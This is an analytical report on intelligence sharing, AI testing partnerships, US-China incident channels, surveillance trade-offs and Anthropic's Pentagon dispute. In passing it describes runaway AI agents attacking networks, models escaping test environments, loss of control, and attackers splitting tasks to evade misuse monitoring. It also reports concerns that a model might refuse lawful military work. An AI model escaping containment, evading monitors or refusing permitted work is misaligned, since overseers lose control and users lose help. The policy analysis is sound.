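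Intelligence agencies' cooperation with their foreign counterparts is a fairly good argument for giving them a large role in AI policy. They have exchanged secrets for decades, and a foreign agency may be unwilling to give its secrets to a commerce ministry. A country that kept its intelligence agencies out of AI policy might therefore lose its allies' warnings as well as its own agencies' knowledge.

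### A coalition to study the worst uses of AI

Shortly before Trump returned to office, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed proposal for such cooperation. It calls for allied governments to work out together what the most dangerous people and states could do with the most advanced AI, and to prepare defences. It also calls for them to study what would happen if people lost control of a highly capable model.

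Most testers look for ways to misuse a company's existing model. Zelikow and his co-authors would also have the coalition build the models that an enemy might build, because testing commercial products would not reveal what a hostile state could do with a model trained on its own military records or sensor data. The coalition would train similar models in secure facilities and use the results to develop countermeasures. It would also learn what signs such a project leaves, which would help intelligence agencies detect others. If a weapons model needed an unusual set of biological data, for example, agencies could watch for people trying to get it.

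Governments lack the staff and computers for this work, so private companies would do most of it. A government institution would act as the intermediary between the companies and the coalition. It would have access to the companies' models and a duty to protect their trade secrets. The coalition's members would pool expertise, research results, energy and money.

Zelikow and colleagues propose building cooperation around the partnership between the American and British AI institutes. They advise against automatically extending it to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That alliance grew out of cooperation on intercepting communications in the Second World War, and a country can be good at interception without having much to offer on AI. Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel matter to the supply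 of AI hardware, but none belongs to the Five Eyes. The paper leaves open which of these or other allies should join.

Although this is a national security plan, it leaves civilian institutes in charge rather than a security agency. America and Britain chose such institutes to lead, and the authors are reluctant to overrule that choice. They also expect American rules on military technology to hinder work with foreigners, and think a civilian lead may help keep political support in several countries. AI companies employ people from all over the world, who may not want to work on a project that protects only one country. The coalition's evaluators would report the risks, and elected governments would weigh them against the benefits. The coalition itself would not regulate companies.

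The plan's obvious danger, which its proponents acknowledge, is that the coalition would deliberately make models capable of terrible harm. Someone might steal one, and rivals might refuse to believe that the work was defensive. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans had one too. I think the risk is easier to justify for cyber operations, where the coalition could repair many of the flaws its models found, than for biology, where a stolen model might stay dangerous for decades.

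### How secrets travel between allies

To see an intelligence report, an official must have a security clearance and a "need to know", which means needing the report for a particular task. When an agency gives a report to a foreign partner, the partner normally can't pass it to a company, a court or a third country without the agency's permission.

This rule makes sense because the agency that collected the information knows how it did so and can judge whether a reader might work out the source. If partners could forward reports freely, agencies would share fewer of them.

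But the rule slows down warnings. Suppose a Canadian agency intercepts a message about a plan to break into a Brazilian power company with an American AI model:

1. The Canadian agency removes details that would reveal the interception and sends a report to the NSA.
2. The NSA wants the AI company to close the attacker's account. Most of the company's staff have no clearance, so the NSA asks the Canadians to approve a version they can read.
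3. Somebody has to warn the power company. Brazil is outside the Five Eyes, so the Canadians must also decide what to tell the Brazilians and who should tell them.

If each of the two approvals takes a day, the warning arrives after two days, but criminals using AI have taken over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Agencies can reduce the delay by writing a less secret version of a report, which officials call a tearline, at the start. A hospital can block a hostile internet address without knowing who discovered it. Allies could agree in advance that anyone under threat may receive certain details immediately, such as hostile addresses, stolen API keys and descriptions of malware. They would sometimes lose a source, because an attacker who finds his address blocked may guess that someone is reading his messages. An AI company that finds an attack in its own logs doesn't face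 this problem and can warn the victim without asking a foreign agency.

A government can also stop sharing intelligence for political reasons. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to accept peace talks. A country that relies on an ally for warnings about AI could lose them for the same reason.

### What allies had built by December 2026

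In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly warned business leaders, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), that frontier models would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urged companies to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to critical ones and rehearse for a break-in. The statement has six signatories because both the NSA and CISA signed for the United States.

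The signatories admit that the actions they recommend are not new. The statement names no attacker, model or software flaw, so it is weak evidence about what the six agencies share in private. Its advantage is that a company in Kenya can follow the same advice as one in Canada. The five countries have not announced a joint body for testing models.

The civilian institutes have cooperated more visibly. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly and share research and model access, according to the AI Security Institute. By October 2025 both were helping Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their safeguards, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In 2026 they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together.

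But this partnership proved fragile. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Four days earlier, the American order against Anthropic had cut off British users of both models. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute as well.

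The Trump administration dropped that request in October. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. On 1 December UK AISI published tests of two OpenAI models without their usual safeguards, so its relationship with at least one American developer was working. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. The October reversal shows that it also depends on the White House's goodwill.

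By November, officials at CAISSI, the American centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). This might give the centre more influence, but foreign partners may wonder whether politics will affect the results it shares.

Britain has meanwhile made agreements with other countries:

- In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and work together on testing methods, the AI Security Institute announced.
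- In October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership, with more emphasis on sharing information about frontier models. They are also exploring staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).
- In November Britain and Norway said they would explore sharing knowledge of AI capabilities and risks. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* includes cooperation on cybersecurity through the two countries' national security agencies.

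The Norwegian agreement is only a statement of intent, but it shows how civilian testers can use security agencies' channels while staying in charge. It also includes a country outside the Five Eyes.

A wider group of institutes belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include Japan, Singapore and Kenya. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, so smaller institutes can learn from larger ones. The network is not an intelligence alliance, and membership doesn't entitle a country to secret warnings or access to unreleased models.

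### Khan's network and the Iraq assessments

The best precedent for intelligence cooperation is the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear supply network. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s. He helped Pakistan towards a bomb, and then he and his business partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran and Libya had both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had not uncovered the trade.

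The CIA and MI6 infiltrated A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities acted on the two agencies' information and had the BBC China, a German ship, diverted to an Italian port. It was carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and sent to Libya through Dubai. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

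No single country could easily have carried out the operation against Khan's network, but it came very late. Khan had been selling nuclear technology since the 1980s, and Iran and North Korea already had it. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in the 1970s because it wanted to watch him. If that is true, the CIA's preference for gathering information helped Khan keep operating.

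The precedent fits AI chips better than AI models. Smuggled chips pass through ports, where officials can seize them if a foreign agency identifies the shipment. A thief can send a model's parameters over the internet, and once he has published them, officials have no shipment to intercept.

The assessments of Iraq's weapons are the main warning against relying on shared intelligence. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The British government published similar claims. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

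Agencies' rules on sharing intelligence contributed to one of their worst errors. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence passed his reports to American intelligence but did not let its officers question him before the war. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, and Curveball admitted years later that he had made it up.

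Sharing intelligence can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign laboratory is training a model to design weapons, and that a report saying so is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report should raise her estimate to 31%, and three independent reports should raise it to 88%. But if three allied agencies are repeating the same informant, her estimate should still be 31%, and she may not know that the reports share a source because each agency is hiding it.

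The public had even less chance of catching the mistakes. Some American analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the CIA's unclassified paper of October 2002 left out or softened many of the doubts in the secret version. A government could repeat this error with a secret claim that a model is dangerous, especially if the claim suits a policy it already favours.

### Using intelligence without relying on it

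The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses secret tips but checks them independently. It has no spies, but its member states may give it satellite pictures, intercepted documents or reports from informants. IAEA staff compare these with their own inspection records and with public information. They then ask the accused country for an explanation or for access to a site, where inspectors can take samples for laboratories to analyse. The director general reports the results to the IAEA's governing board, which is made up of member states.

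In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's own samples suggested that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium. American satellite pictures then helped the agency identify two suspected waste sites, but this intelligence could not secure access to them. When the agency asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Independent checking worked well in one part of the Iraq case. The United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks the agency found that they were forged, partly because they contained mistakes that anyone familiar with Niger's government could spot. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, but the agency had no power over what governments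 did next.

Inspectors can lose their independence if they get too close to intelligence agencies. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used a UN inspection body in Iraq as cover for spying. This made it easier for Iraq to portray all inspectors as spies.

No international body has a right to inspect AI developers comparable to the IAEA's right to inspect nuclear sites. Any competent tester could still check a tip about an open-weight model by downloading and testing it, and a second institute could repeat the test. A tip about a model inside a company's or an army's own data centre is much harder to check, because outsiders need access to test it and a country could show inspectors a weaker model. The IAEA's method could therefore already work for Chinese open-weight models, but applying it to the secret projects that Zelikow and colleagues worry about most would require new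 inspection rights.

### Warnings between rivals

The United States and China held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. American officials wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as a theoretical problem and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally view American proposals for restrictions as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), alarm in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel.

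American officials announced plans for an incident line shortly before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the governments did agree to set up the line. Economic officials have run much of the dialogue. The first session took place within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side.

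On 10 November Bessent said the channel would let the US and China warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

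Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. In the same week, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two governments are evidently willing to discuss accidents while trying to hold each other back.

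Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to tell each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent entering a website or network in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

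These thresholds would produce very different channels. Under Triolo's threshold, the United States would have to report an agent that wandered into a Chinese university's website and did no damage. That might mean many trivial alerts, but it would also give officials practice before a crisis. The United States moved towards compulsory reporting in October, when Trump's new task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

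A warning about a runaway AI agent is unusually easy to share with a rival. The evidence comes from the developer's logs, so there may be no spy or intercepted message to protect. The sender also has a strong reason to share it, because an American AI agent's attack on a Chinese power company could look like an attack by the US government. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised a similar danger in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of accidents that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

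The recipient still has to believe the warning, and a government could falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Including technical details that help the recipient block the agent would make the warning more credible. The recipient also has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

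Rivals can share warnings about terrorists too. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a large gathering, about two weeks before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. American intelligence agencies must generally warn people, including foreigners, if they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, although the agencies can make exceptions to protect a source. Every country would have an interest in sharing similar warnings about a group trying to make a pathogen with AI, since an epidemic could spread anywhere.

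A sensible division might look like this:

| Information | Close allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway agent is attacking networks | Yes | Yes, with details that help block it |
| Terrorists are planning an attack | Yes | Yes, without revealing the source |
| Ways to isolate a model during tests | Yes | Yes |
| An undisclosed software flaw | Sometimes | Not until a repair is available |
| Tasks that test for help with biological weapons | A few cleared specialists | No |
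| How an agency watches foreign hackers | Rarely | No |

Testing methods are the hardest to categorize. Teaching a rival to stop a model from leaving its test environment makes everyone safer, but explaining which biological questions worry testers most could help the rival's weapons scientists. Zelikow made a similar distinction when he told the Hoover Institution that China could join talks on general AI safety and a group of countries that supply AI technology, but not the inner group studying the most dangerous capabilities.

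### Countries outside the alliances

Most countries belong to neither the Five Eyes nor the network of AI institutes. Their hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, so the same attacks work on them. A foreign agency may choose to warn these countries, but they usually can't request an unreleased model or see the secret evidence behind an American decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes access to frontier models as moving out of open politics and into national security.

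Zelikow and colleagues describe, without endorsing, a bargain that would include more countries, modelled on President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace initiative. The leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe AI with others that agreed to regulate their own AI activities, and could enforce the bargain by controlling hardware exports. A country like Brazil would get something in return for cooperating, though the supplying countries would still decide who qualified.

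The United Nations is open to every country but much weaker. Its Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 researchers from different regions, published its first assessment in July 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and helped lead the Geneva session on safety. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she wants to link the panel with the AI institutes so that more countries help decide what testers measure. A scientific panel can explain how attackers use AI, but it works too slowly to warn a hospital about an attack in time.

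A shared register of incidents would be more useful for that. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to keep one and to set standards for containing models that are good at hacking. They want the register to become public eventually, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Developers could supply most of the entries from their own logs, so the body would need few secrets from intelligence agencies. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to draw up global principles for frontier AI, but that Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

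## Surveillance, privacy and the limits of watching users

Shared warnings and incident registers help only after someone has noticed an attacker. To detect more attackers, companies and governments can watch more people. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers how much surveillance might be needed if a technology let small groups cause mass destruction.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

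Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have it. As an example, he imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He thinks we were lucky that real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

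Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

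Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them could destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, the world would still lose 80 cities. Threats of prison wouldn't deter these people, so governments would have to intercept almost everyone who began to prepare an attack. A single country that refused would endanger all the others, so he adds global governance to preventive policing.

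Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems classify what the wearer is doing, and officers watch anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. Governments could not build it overnight, and a dangerous discovery might give them only days of warning, so they might have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism".

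He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He argues that it gives us a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but does not judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. For the near term he suggests narrower measures, mostly rules for suppliers, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

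### Replies to Bostrom

Some critics doubt his numbers. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a billion did, there would be eight in the world, and ordinary detective work might have a chance of finding them.

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppressive surveillance could radicalise people and so enlarge the residual. If a surveillance system halved each plotter's chance of success but doubled the number of plotters, the expected number of successful plots would not change. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is a testable hypothesis rather than a finding.

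*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another forum essay, disputes that a state with total surveillance would use it to protect people. It argues that such a state could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics. In a discussion below the essay, its author adds that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could also defeat an engineered virus. One of Bostrom's defenders answers that a black ball is by definition something these defences can't stop. That is fair, but it means a government can't tell from the hypothesis whether a particular technology is a black ball. Nothing in the public record of AI misuse comes close to one.

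To prevent abuse, Bostrom proposes designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only what they need. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) sketches a related idea, "provably beneficial surveillance". Nobody has shown that either approach would stop a government determined to misuse surveillance.

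Even honest officials would make mistakes. Bostrom thinks that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. When attackers are rare, a filter that flagged only a hundred innocent people for each real plotter would be performing well.

### Searching for rare attackers

Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies have 1.2 billion users and that one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning a serious attack. An automatic filter catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 1,188 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent people, so about one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker.

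If p is the share of users who are attackers, s the share of attackers the filter catches and f the share of innocent people it flags, the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When attackers are this rare, the share of flags that are right is roughly sp/f. Raising s from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing, while cutting f to a tenth of its value makes about one flag in a hundred right. The filter would do much better against a more common crime. If one user in 10,000 were a fraudster, 9% of its flags would be right, even at the original f.

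Companies can improve on this by reviewing flags in stages. Suppose that a slower automatic check of each flagged account's history keeps the flag on 90% of the attackers and clears 99% of the innocent people, and that human reviewers then keep the flag on 90% of the remaining attackers and clear 95% of the remaining innocent people.

| Stage | Attackers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
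|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| Closer automatic check | 1,069 | 12,000 | 8% |
| Human review | 962 | 600 | 62% |

The company now misses 238 attackers instead of 12, and it still sends 600 innocent people to the police. At half an hour per case, it needs about four full-time reviewers, compared with about 350 if people read every account the filter flagged. But the closer check uses each flagged person's earlier conversations, so the company has to store them.

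The improvement also depends on the stages making different mistakes. If the filter wrongly flags a crime novelist, the closer check may well do the same. If that check cleared only 90% of the innocent people it reviewed, 6,000 of them would still be flagged, and 14% of the remaining flags would be right. These figures also assume that the company screens everyone once. If it screened them every month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would produce twelve times as many false flags a year.

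Governments have had the same problem when screening travellers and phone users. The European Union has airline passengers' booking records screened for possible terrorists and serious criminals. At an assumed accuracy of 99.9%, this would produce 500,000 false alarms a year, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025). Leaked documents on SKYNET, an NSA programme that searched Pakistani phone data for terrorists, put its false positive rate between 0.008% and 0.18%. The higher rate could mean that 99,000 of the 55 million people in the data were wrongly labelled, according to *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017). Even the lower rate, which the paper says would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, would mean 4,400.

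### When American officials can read conversations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before searching someone's private papers. To get one, they must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records or dialled phone numbers, because they voluntarily give this information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Taken literally, it would leave conversations with a chatbot unprotected, since users also give these to a company.

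Courts have since limited the doctrine. In 2010 a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails held by an internet provider, and in 2018 the Supreme Court required one for a week or more of a phone's location records. The same reasoning should apply to what people tell chatbots, which is at least as private as their emails, but the Supreme Court does not seem to have ruled on this. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also protects the contents of many stored messages, but Congress wrote it long before chatbots existed, and it is unclear how well it covers them. The Act lets a company disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency that risks death or serious injury.

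The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not companies, which is why OpenAI can scan its users' conversations without a warrant. If a law ordered companies to scan conversations, judges might treat the companies as agents of the state and throw out the evidence. Requiring companies to report what they have already found is easier to defend than requiring them to search everyone.

The rules are looser for foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA and other agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. There are nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). An AI company with foreign users could plausibly count as a communications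 provider, but there is no public information on whether agencies have used Section 702 to collect chatbot conversations.

The dispute is mostly about Americans who talk to these targets. Their messages end up in the same database, and officials can search it for an American's name without a warrant. Grayer (2026) reports in *FISA* that senior officials say the programme helps them stop terrorist attacks and ransomware. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that agencies shouldn't need another warrant to look at information they had already collected. Reformers from both parties reply that searching without a warrant lets the government get around the Fourth Amendment to read Americans' messages.

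Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on reforms. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) explains that collection continues because existing court orders last until 17 March 2027. In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were trying to renew Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, opposed renewal without major reforms.

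### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European courts apply a different test. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, a government may interfere with private life only if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and if the interference is "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate to the aim. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar conditions.

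These tests have allowed some mass surveillance. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's former system broke the Convention, partly because no independent body authorised it. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice barred governments from making phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight ordinary crime. It allowed such orders for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security.

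The Court of Justice applied the same approach to airline passengers in 2022. It limited the screening of their records, required staff to check each automatic match and barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. By analogy, a European government that ordered every chatbot conversation scanned would have trouble defending a filter that flags a thousand innocent people for each attacker. It could more easily defend staged review of a few narrowly defined subjects, such as how to make a known pathogen spread more easily.

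### The case for targeted powers

Security officials can fairly point out that successful attacks also destroy liberty. Attacks kill people, and frightened survivors may vote to give up much of their own freedom. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. People who want to avoid Bostrom's panopticon therefore have a strong reason to help the police prevent an attack that would increase public support for it.

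Narrow surveillance powers sometimes work better than broad ones. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the agency's programmes in 2013, a US oversight board examined two of them. It found no case in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. But it found value in Section 702, under which analysts choose particular foreign targets.

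A similar power over AI conversations could have firm limits. A judge could approve 90 days of access to a named account, or to accounts that had sought help with a specified step in making a weapon. Investigators would then have to delete anything irrelevant. An expiry date in the law would force legislators to reconsider the power, although the continuing collection under Section 702 shows that one doesn't always stop surveillance on time.

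### Identity checks, stored conversations and research

A company can make false alarms less common by monitoring fewer people more closely. Suppose it offers its most dangerous capabilities only to 100,000 customers whose identities it has verified, and 50 of them are attackers. The same filter would flag about 50 attackers and 100 innocent people, so one flag in three would be correct instead of one in a thousand. Everyone else could use an ordinary model with much less monitoring.

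Identity checks have their own drawbacks. A dissident may have good reason not to give her name, and a self-taught security researcher may have no employer to vouch for him. Stored identity documents also attract thieves. In 2025 the messaging company Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through one of its suppliers.

Monitoring also requires companies to keep conversations for a while. Before June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had agreements that the company would store none of their data. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping their conversations for 30 days. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that it needs stored data to connect activity "across time and accounts". This is reasonable, since attackers had hidden their purposes by splitting work into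 small tasks. Anthropic also says it has never trained models on business data without explicit permission.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. A hospital may have promised its patients that no outside company would keep their records. A security firm's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws, which a thief who copied the logs could use to attack the firm's clients. Data held by a company can also end up in court. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

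Anthropic softened the rule within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Customers can now keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI has announced a system for monitoring misuse without keeping business customers' conversations. But the standard retention period for Anthropic's most capable models is still 30 days unless the company authorises an exception, according to its help page *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Customer-controlled storage leaves Anthropic with less data, but it makes monitoring depend more on the customer's honesty, because a customer who is the attacker may tamper with the records.

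Biologists and security researchers bear more of these burdens than other users, because their ordinary work looks like preparation for an attack. A vaccine developer asks how a virus enters cells, and a penetration tester asks how to get past a login page. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of 100,000 such researchers instead of 0.1%, that would be 5,000 people rather than 100. Some would stop asking or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, so the company would see less of the field it most needs to understand. Vetting researchers through their laboratories or employers would help, as long as independent researchers had another way to qualify.

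### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and became the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

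On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

The Pentagon argues that elected officials, not a contractor, should decide how the military acts within the law. It also fears that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from one agency's researchers and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The worry about reliability is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker one for forbidding every contractor from using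 Claude in Pentagon work. The military also reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

- On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that a company openly enforcing its contract was not that. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.
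- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought that the law requires malicious intent.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two laws differ, which is why both rulings can stand. A supplier's safeguards can be a security risk under the Washington court's reading. That could discourage other developers from building limits into models they hope to sell to the government.

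In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the exclusion stands. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management,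 a much broader restriction than the two prohibitions described in court.

The Pentagon refused to let a supplier prohibit the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, though it has not said that it plans such surveillance. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered frontier models, is part of the Pentagon. If it also led AI oversight, developers would depend on the goodwill of a department that had blacklisted one of them for restricting surveillance.

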